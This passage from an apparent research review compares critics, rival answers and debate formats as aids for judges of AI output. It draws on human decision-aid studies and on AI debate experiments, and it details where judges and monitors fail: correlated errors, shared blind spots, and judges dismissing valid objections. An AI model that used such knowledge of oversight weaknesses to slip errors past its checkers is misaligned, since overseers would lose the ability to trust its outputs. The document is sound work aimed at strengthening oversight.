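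At first, when one researcher preferred one plan to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised preferences. It rose to 68% only among the revised preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one plan at least two points above the other. Even on these relatively clear cases, other researchers' scores agreed only an estimated 77% of the time.

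Some of the disagreement came from haste. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the plan. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per plan, including discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and another 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. More time would probably not remove these two kinds of disagreement.

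The AI judges did worse. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested, matched the chosen preference in 60% of pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Several changed their estimates noticeably when the two plans appeared in the opposite order.

Nobody argued for the plans in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a debate would have helped. An opponent could have caught some of the misreadings. An opponent could also have pointed to earlier work that a researcher didn't know about, a gap that accounted for another 9% of the disagreements. It is less clear what an opponent could do about a disagreement over how much novelty matters, since no passage in either plan would settle it and the judge might side with the better advocate.

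## Decision aids that show people an objection or a second recommendation

A doctor who receives an AI system's suggested diagnosis has much the same job as the judge in a debate experiment, because both must decide whether to accept someone else's answer. Researchers have tested whether people make better use of AI advice when they also see an objection to it or a second recommendation. The decision-makers in these experiments were all human, and most were paid online participants.

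The researchers usually count two kinds of mistake separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A judge can make the same two mistakes about an answer. When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. If a is the share of advice that is right, then

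accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

Since advice is usually right more often than it is wrong, a small rise in under-reliance can cancel out a larger fall in over-reliance.

### A different recommendation

The simplest form of opposition is a second verdict without reasons. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had 428 online workers decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. Some workers also saw another person's verdict. The researchers had collected these verdicts beforehand from people who agreed with the model often (77% of the time), about half the time, or seldom (30%).

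All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When the second opinions usually agreed with the model, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Accuracy did not change significantly. The table applies these two changes to AI models of different accuracy, assuming people would react to each model in the same way.

| Share of advice that is right | Gain from rejecting more wrong advice | Loss from rejecting more right advice | Change in accuracy |
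|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 points | 3.1 points | +2.9 points |
| 66% | 4.1 points | 4.0 points | about 0 |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | −1.6 points |
| 90% | 1.2 points | 5.5 points | −4.3 points |

So a method can reduce over-reliance by twice as much as it increases under-reliance and still leave accuracy unchanged or slightly worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with advice that was also right 75% of the time. Its conditions changed how often people accepted the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When acceptance of right advice rose by one point, rejection of wrong advice fell by about 0.9 points.

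Lu and colleagues' second opinions could not have helped much, because disagreement was only weak evidence that the model was wrong. The people who usually agreed with the model disagreed with it on about 2.7 of the 15 reviews it got right and 2.0 of the five it got wrong, so even when they disagreed, the model was more likely to be right than wrong. The people who seldom agreed with the model disagreed at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong, so their disagreement was almost no help in identifying its errors. Yet their opinions reduced reliance on the model the most.

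The workers may not have had much else to base their answers on. Reading all 20 reviews, each 280 to 300 words long, would take most people over 20 minutes, but the median worker finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. The results therefore probably apply more to hurried labelling than to careful review.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told 516 workers that the second opinions came either from another person or from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four versions of the experiment, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them.

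A third experiment, with 336 workers, provided second opinions only on request. Just over a third of the workers who had this option ever used it. The most encouraging result comes from 31 workers who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the model. They accepted 47% of the wrong advice, compared with 61% for workers without second opinions who were matched to them on traits such as age and education. Their under-reliance did not rise significantly. However, people who choose to ask may be more careful in general, and the matching can't rule this out.

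In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. They received recommendations with reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five were no better than three. They relied too much on advisers who agreed with each other. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

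Some of the benefit of three advisers may have come from counting votes. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the advisers had learned from the same data, but participants could have improved by following the majority without thinking harder about the dissenter's reasons.

### Arguments for and against

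In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested showing people arguments for both sides of a claim. They split 80 people into five groups of 16 and asked each person to check 20 claims. The claims were written to be hard to verify, and half were true. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation of why a claim was true or false. Another saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The other three groups saw Wikipedia passages, the passages with an explanation, or only the claim.

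| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing both sides instead of a one-sided explanation raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so overall accuracy works out to about 76% with one side and 69% with both. Seeing both sides would have raised overall accuracy only if ChatGPT had been right on less than 60% of the claims.

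People who saw both sides were not told which verdict ChatGPT favoured, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from withholding good advice rather than from adding arguments against it. A decision aid that showed the verdict as well as both arguments might do better.

The false arguments also varied in how easily a reader could spot the mistake. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and that only one spacecraft has visited it. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim, an error readers could notice without outside knowledge. For a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, one explanation ranked him third for career wins and the other ranked him fifth, and a reader who didn't already know his rank couldn't tell which was invented.

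In 27% of the accounts participants gave of their decisions, they said both explanations supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the false side when instructed to. This probably made two-sided explanations more useful than they would be with a newer model, which could argue for either side more convincingly.

The Wikipedia passages helped people about as much as two-sided explanations did when ChatGPT was wrong. But people spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. Overall accuracy was 73% with the passages and 74% with one-sided explanations.

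People can sometimes make fewer mistakes of both kinds without seeing an objection or a second recommendation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. For people who also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in overall accuracy was large (72.5% compared with 48.5%).

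Explanations brought no such improvement on visual puzzles. In a separate study of 27 people, they made participants more confident about these puzzles but not more accurate. *From Text to Trust* (2025) likewise reports that adding a language model's analysis to predictions of income and reoffending had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. A plausible reason is that readers can't check whether a particular defendant will reoffend the way they can check each step of a logical argument. If so, people may benefit more from a checkable argument for one side than from uncheckable arguments for both.

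### An objection to the advice

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested objections on 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups discussed whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from an AI model. The researchers had left Black defendants with few prior offences out of the model's training data, so its predictions for them were poor. GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, arguing against either the model's prediction or the majority's initial opinion. In some groups it made three short criticisms at the start, and in others it responded throughout the discussion.

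Only the critic that kept arguing against the model's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with no critic. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269), or at most about seven percentage points. The experiment tested four kinds of critic, so one result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. None of the critics significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice, so the study does not show that objections reduced over-reliance.

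The improvement came mainly in decisions about defendants similar to those in the model's training data, but an objection should have been most valuable for the other defendants, for whom the model was right only 37.5% of the time. The critic knew the model's prediction but had no information about its training. In one discussion the critic asked whether the model was biased against Black defendants, a good question that the group had no direct way to answer.

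Groups with the most effective critic wrote about 200 more words in their discussions. They were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did (3.8 compared with 4.4 out of 5). Cosier's students, by contrast, found conflicting advice more helpful but forecast no better with it. In both cases, people's impressions were a poor guide to whether the conflict had helped.

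Most measures of perceived workload did not differ between Chiang and colleagues' groups, but some people in similar experiments doubted that a critic was worth the effort. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which studied groups whose members had unequal power, quotes a junior participant who thought it was better to save the energy if the outcome would be the same. Another participant felt less isolated because someone else had also disagreed.

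A critic that objects to every recommendation gives no sign of which ones are wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tried showing objections only to people who seemed too trusting. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients. After every problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI system out of 10. When doctors trusted the system highly, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they trusted it less. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

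GPT-4o wrote the objections, each giving one or two reasons why a recommendation might be wrong without rejecting it completely. When people saw objections only while their trust was above 8, over-reliance at those moments fell by 10–23%. Over-reliance and under-reliance combined fell by 19–36%, so people were not just rejecting more advice indiscriminately. Showing objections to every recommendation helped less, and when the AI system was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with these constant objections than with none.

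Part of the benefit may come from making people slow down. In another experiment, a ten-second pause with no new arguments also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The method also depends on people reporting their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but could not reliably detect when it was very high or very low. People overseeing difficult AI work would rarely learn the correct answer after each decision, so their trust might have little to do with how reliable the system was.

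### Comparing objections with alternatives

None of these experiments directly compares an objection alone with a rival recommendation. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, come closest. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had seen only the hotel's name and website. An AI model advised them and was wrong about eight of the reviews. There were four conditions:

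- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the prediction, with the model's evidence both for and against it highlighted
- the prediction and its supporting words, plus a second model's opposite prediction and supporting words

People who saw the second model's prediction over-relied on the first model significantly less than those who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001), and less than those who saw one model's evidence for and against (p = 0.009). People may take contrary evidence more seriously when another system has used it to reach a different conclusion. But the comparison changes both the source of the evidence and the recommendation, so it can't show which mattered.

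Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Reingold and colleagues took this as a sign that the second prediction had not simply made people reject more advice, whether right or wrong. That conclusion seems too strong. With advice that is right 60% of the time, accepting both right and wrong advice ten percentage points less often would lower accuracy by only two points, a difference that could easily go undetected with about 45 people per group.

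Most of these experiments also used questions with two possible answers, where an objection is almost the same as an alternative. Anyone who argues against the prediction that a defendant will reoffend is in effect arguing that the defendant won't. Some researchers also use the same name for both structures. The "devil's advocate" in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) has to pick and argue for a rival to the job applicant the group prefers, which is closer to dialectical inquiry.

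Srinivasan and Thomason tested both kinds of opposition, but in separate experiments. In the one where the language model Llama 3.1 gave the advice, highly trusting people saw an argument for the other answer instead of a list of doubts. Their over-reliance was 42%, compared with 56% for people who saw no such argument. This result can't be compared fairly with the one for the list of doubts, because the source of the advice also differed.

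The diagnosis task would suit a direct comparison of an objection with a second recommendation better than the science questions, because it offered four possible conditions instead of two answers. An objection to a diagnosis of bronchitis would leave the doctor with three other conditions to consider. An argument for pneumonia would direct the doctor to one of those three, which might also be wrong.

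## What happens when both answers are wrong

Suppose the patient has one of the other two conditions instead of bronchitis or pneumonia. A doctor who has to choose between the AI system's diagnosis and the rival one will be wrong, however good the arguments are. An objection to bronchitis could still help, because someone can notice that a symptom doesn't fit bronchitis without knowing what the patient does have.

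The main difference between critique and a competing proposal is that a critic can expose an error without knowing the solution, while a judge who must choose between two answers can catch an error only if the rival answer is right.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A rival system answers the same questions but gets only four of those 20 right, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Even a perfect judge who chooses between the two answers can correct at most four errors.

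Suppose the judge has a critic instead of a rival answer. The critic finds the flaw in 60% of the 20 wrong answers, and the judge believes it 80% of the time, so they catch 20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6 errors. The critic also objects to 10% of the 80 correct answers. If the judge believes 30% of these mistaken objections, they cause 80 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 2.4 false alarms.

To find the point at which the two structures catch equally many errors, let r be the share of the proposer's wrong answers on which the rival is right, and j the chance that the judge picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. Let c be the share of wrong answers in which the critic finds the flaw, and b the chance that the judge believes a valid objection. The structures break even when

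r × j = c × b

With a perfect judge, the rival would have to correctly answer 48% of the questions the proposer got wrong, or 9.6 of the 20 instead of four.

This condition is still too generous to the rival, which may also be wrong where the proposer was right. The judge might then replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the two systems are equally accurate, there are as many questions that only the proposer gets right as questions that only the rival gets right. For every r × j errors the judge corrects, the judge therefore introduces r × (1 − j) new ones, and the condition becomes

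r × (2j − 1) = c × b

The table shows the results for a judge who picks the right answer 80% of the time when only one is right.

| Second system | Wrong answers caught | Right answers lost | Wrong answers still accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, right on 4 of the 20 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 82.4 |
| Rival, right on 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 15.2 | 84.8 |
| Rival, right on 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
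| Rival, right on 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 10.4 | 89.6 |
| Critic | 9.6 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 77.6 |

To leave as few wrong answers as the critic, the rival must be right on 16 of the 20. That is 80%, the same as its overall success rate, so the two systems' errors would have to be completely unrelated. If the judge picks correctly less than 74% of the time, no rival of equal accuracy can match this critic.

The rival does better in the last column, because a critic leaves 12 questions without an accepted answer. If a right answer does v times as much good as a wrong one does harm, then compared with accepting everything, the critic is worth 9.6 − 2.4v, and the rival that is right on four of the 20 is worth 2.4 + 2.4v. The rival is the better choice when v is above 1.5. That might be true for someone who needs a suggestion for every question and loses little from a bad one, but not for a developer worried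 about rewarding wrong answers in training.

### A test with two freely chosen answers

In this example, the judge has to accept one of the two answers. A judge who can also reject both could in principle avoid the problem, especially if each debater points out the other's mistakes. Elasky and Nakasako tested this in February 2026, with AI models as debaters and judges.

They compared seven formats. In six, the judge saw one or two answers, presented alone, with a separate defence of each, or with a debate (proposer-critic for one answer, dual-proposer for two). In the seventh, the judge attempted the task without help. Debaters could take any position, and a judge with two answers could rule that both were right or both were wrong.

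GPT-5-mini debated in front of the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B in front of Qwen3-4B. The tasks came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. After answering, the debaters gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches.

The most striking results came from the GPT-5 models on programming problems with two proposers.

| What the judge saw | False positives | Correct verdicts when both programs were wrong |
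|---|---|---|
| Two programs alone | 30% | – |
| Two programs with separate defences | 39% | 62% |
| Two programs with a debate | 90% | 11% |

The two columns are probably not separate evidence. A judge who is right in only 11% of both-wrong cases has accepted at least one wrong program in the other 89%, and these errors account for almost all of the false-positive rate.

The debate seems to have made the judge's verdicts less accurate. Compared with showing the programs alone, adding separate defences changed only 4.6% of verdicts, while adding a debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy.

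Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Schwenk and Cosier had suspected a similar pressure to choose in people who read a plan and a counterplan. But in preliminary data from the AI experiment, judges also leaned towards ruling both answers correct, which is a different mistake. This mistake would be easy to miss in the overall accuracy, because both programs were correct in 82% of these rounds.

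The 90% figure is in serious doubt, though, because Elasky and colleagues later traced it to faulty tests and task descriptions rather than to a weakness of debate itself. If a program does what the description asks but fails a mistaken test, the benchmark labels it incorrect. A debater can then truthfully defend the program, and if the judge sensibly accepts that defence, the verdict is counted as a false positive.

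The February experiment used a version of BigCodeBench that Elasky and Nakasako had cleaned after finding 171 broken tests and 208 ambiguous descriptions among the 1,140 original tasks. But a later audit of the same tasks flagged problems in 646 of them, so the first cleaning probably missed many. By June, Elasky and colleagues had stopped using BigCodeBench because of problems with its labels.

Faulty tests can't account for all of debate's poor results. Elasky and Nakasako compared dual-proposer debate with its consultancy baseline in eight conditions, and debate led to significantly less accurate verdicts in six. Only four of the eight conditions used programming problems, so at least two of those six used ARC-AGI, where an answer is right only if it matches a fixed grid. The finding that debate can hurt a weak AI judge seems more reliable than the size of the effect measured on programming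 problems.

### One proposer and better speeches

Debate between one proposer and a critic mostly lost to consultancy too, with five losses, two ties and one win in eight comparisons. On the programming problems, judges who saw only the answers did significantly better than judges in either debate format. So the judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer, but generally not from the speeches about it.

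The single win came with best-of-4 sampling. Khan and colleagues had used the same method with 16 versions of each argument. The answers stayed the same. The table shows the GPT-5 judge's accuracy on ARC-AGI with one proposer.

| Format | One version of each speech | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer-critic debate | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% |

Debate improved because its false positives fell by 14.7 percentage points, while consultancy's stayed about the same. With the Qwen models, best-of-4 sampling also helped proposer-critic debate more than consultancy on ARC-AGI, by 8.8 points. On the programming problems, it helped consultancy slightly more, by 1.9 points with GPT-5 and 2.3 with Qwen. With two proposers, none of the four differences was significant.

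This result weakly suggests that good arguments help more in a dispute about one answer than in a dispute between two. That is plausible, because a better argument can't make a wrong rival answer right. But a better argument could have helped the judge reject both answers, so the fact that choosing between two wrong answers always gives a wrong one doesn't fully explain the result.

Proposer-critic debate also helped on the hardest questions, which both model families mostly got wrong. Its answer accuracy on those questions was 18.4 points higher than consultancy's, but consultancy produced more accurate verdicts at every level of difficulty.

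None of these results shows that a critic would have caught the errors that got past the judge in dual-proposer debate. The researchers compared each debate format only with its own baseline, which had either one answer or two, and not with the other formats. Comparing the formats' accuracies directly would be misleading anyway, because a judge of two answers has four possible verdicts, while a judge of one answer has two.

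The judges were also small models, even by the standards of early 2026. The same researchers later found that proposer-critic debate did help more capable judges. They did not test dual-proposer debate with those judges because they had abandoned it early, reasoning that debaters have no incentive to engage with each other when the judge scores each one only on its own final answer.

### How often models make the same mistakes

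The worked comparison depends heavily on r, the share of the proposer's errors that the rival avoids. Elasky and Nakasako's figures allow a rough estimate of r. Both GPT-5 programs were correct in 82% of rounds, and a single program was correct in about 84%, so both were wrong in about 14% and exactly one was wrong in about 4%. When a given program was wrong, the other was right only about one time in eight, which is worse than the four in 20 of the example. Both programs came from the same model, so the high overlap in their errors is not surprising.

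For two different models, the overlap depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate at which two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap to expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The formula works for any two systems that are each either right or wrong. If both have the error rate f, it implies that

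r = (1 − f)(1 − ρ)

When f is 20%, the example's rival, which was right on four of the 20, has an error correlation of 0.75 with the proposer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims and found much lower average correlations, between 0.26 and 0.42. At those correlations, the rival would be right on about nine to 12 of the 20. The original example therefore describes a second copy of the same model better than it describes a different one.

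In the example, a rival that was right on ten of the 20 would reduce the number of accepted errors from 20 to 14. The critic would still remove more, but if it found only 35% of the flaws instead of 60%, it would do slightly worse than that rival. A critic could do that badly because critics share blind spots too. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, disagreement from a second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors. Their models only accepted or rejected short claims, however, and a critic that searches an answer for flaws might do better.

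Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For nine judges, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but independent votes would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, and overall it did no better than its best member (72.0% compared with 71.8%). The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

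If every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this happens across 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, so even a perfect judge choosing among the 67 answers could be right on at most 94.8%. The rate was 7.9% for programming and 12.7% for science questions without multiple-choice options. The maths figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%) because it is based on only 17 problems that every model failed. With two answers instead of 67, both would normally be wrong on a much larger share of questions.

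Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate when there are three or more models. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. All three could then fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

### Shared errors that produce no disagreement

When a question has one correct answer, two different answers warn the judge that at least one is wrong. If both sides give the same wrong answer, there is nothing to debate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared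 with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to multiple-choice questions with one especially tempting wrong option.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which people had independently written programs for the same missile-defence task. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Across a million further test cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated. The human-written programs in the original experiment also shared many failures, so the problem is not limited to AI models.

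Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The task required checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the one through all three has a radius of 13. A faulty program would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

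If both programs had this bug, the judge would have no reason to doubt either of them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A critic could expose the bug by trying three points almost in a line, but a critic who misunderstood the geometry in the same way probably wouldn't think to try them.

An AI judge may also share the mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models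 became more capable. If that trend continues, a rival as good as the proposer will be right less often when the proposer is wrong.

### Allowing "neither" and mixing model families

Giving the judge an explicit "neither" option is clearly better than forcing a choice, but Elasky and Nakasako's judges had this option and used it too rarely. Their experiment did not test asking the judge to rule on each answer separately before seeing the other, which a developer could do and which would at least prevent the judge from accepting one answer because of a flaw in the other.

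In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) used debates to compare the abilities of AI models. They avoided the both-wrong case by giving one debater the official answer to defend and having the other invent an alternative. They worried that letting both debaters choose their answers would amplify the judge's biases when both were wrong. Their method works for a benchmark with an answer key, but developers need a judge only when they don't have one.

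Their results also show that the choice can go badly when one answer is right. Mistral 7B, a small model, won only 10% of its debates against the much stronger DeepSeek V3 even when it had the official answer, so j in the worked comparison was about 0.1 for that pairing. A strong rival can therefore do considerable harm by displacing right answers that a weaker system has to defend.

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different families reduces shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, pairing models across families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a less accurate model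 from another family may be a worse partner than a more accurate one from the same family.

Using models from different families seems to matter more when one model checks another's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking across families brought larger gains than checking within a family or self-checking. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family. A checker may find a similar model's reasoning convincing because it would have reasoned the same way. Family may have made less difference in Gorbett and colleagues' study because the models judged fixed claims that none of them had written.

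This favours using a critic and judge from different model families, which Elasky and colleagues have not done in their published experiments. They thought a commenter was probably right to suggest that a critic and judge from the same family might miss the same errors.

Lu, Teehan and their team also describe a way to make up for the critic's lack of an alternative, which is to have the proposer generate answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. In the worked comparison, that would be 77.6 right out of 88 accepted, or 88%, which is better than the 82.4% from choosing between the proposer and the weakest rival. However, this assumes that the proposer has some chance of answering each question correctly. If it makes the same mistake every time, more attempts only give the checker more chances to accept that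 mistake.

Voting can help even when errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and took the majority result. Average failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting could not remove the circle bug when two of the three programs had it.

Before relying on any of these remedies, a developer can measure the problem by counting how often both systems are wrong on questions with known answers. Chen uses such a count to set an upper limit on how much any method of choosing between the answers could gain, before anyone pays to build one. The limit applies only to questions like those in the sample, which may be much easier than the work the developer wants to oversee.

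Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to detect shared errors when the correct answers are unknown. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

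## Whether the judge checks the critic's objection

A critic can find a real error and still not change the verdict. Elasky and colleagues give an example from a programming task about blocking points on a grid. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input n was 0. The critic warned that n = 0 would break the program, although it wrongly expected the output to be 0. The judge, a small AI model (gpt-oss-20B), only had to trace three lines of code to check the objection. Instead it wrote a table of checks that listed a special case for n = 0, which the program did not have, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

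Another AI judge, Qwen3.5-35B, checked a similar objection and reached the right verdict. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposer's program treated every s below n as impossible, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the program, it traced the examples in the task, found that they all worked, and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge rederived it and tried n = 3 with s = 3. Three nodes give a sum of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program.

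The judge treated the objection as testimony to weigh against the proposer's account in the grid task, but as a claim to test in the tree task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a strict form of the second approach for human judges, in which an AI system's words count as evidence only through a check that the person carries out. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and violates one of them. Checking one requirement at random would expose the violation 2% of the time. A critic who names the clash saves the organiser nearly all of the search, but the organiser still has to look at the two entries.

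### Five pairs of debaters and judges

The two examples come from the May 2026 study in which Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. In each of five pairs of AI models, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. The judge could see the whole task and answer, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote.

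The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks alone, how much debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy, in points, and how often the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy, debate) |
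|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the estimates for the two on logic are imprecise because there were few puzzles (the 95% confidence interval for the Claude pair runs from 6 to 26 points). The other two pairs showed no significant gain, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a gain larger than three to five points.

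Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. These errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while rejections of correct answers changed by less than three. The critic could also help by agreeing with a correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected many correct answers when it saw only the answer, and adding a critique raised its acceptance of them by 33 points.

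A judge's ability to solve the problems did not determine whether it benefited. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13% of the puzzles but gained as much as Qwen3.5-35B, which solved 65% of its problems. A judge can confirm that one cell of a grid breaks a rule without being able to solve the whole grid.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check what the critic says.

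Whether a critic helps depends on whether it checks answers better than the judge does. The researchers had first considered a simpler explanation, that a critic might help because models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. In every pair, the debater was better at checking: models that solved 60–74% of the tasks classified 76–91% of answers correctly. But this was just as true of the two pairs that gained nothing. The judge also has the easier job of checking, so being better at checking than at solving doesn't by itself give the critic an advantage over the judge.

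The error rates make this clear. The table gives the share of answers that the critic and the judge each classified wrongly.

| Debater and judge | Judge with answer only | Critic | Judge after one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
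| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

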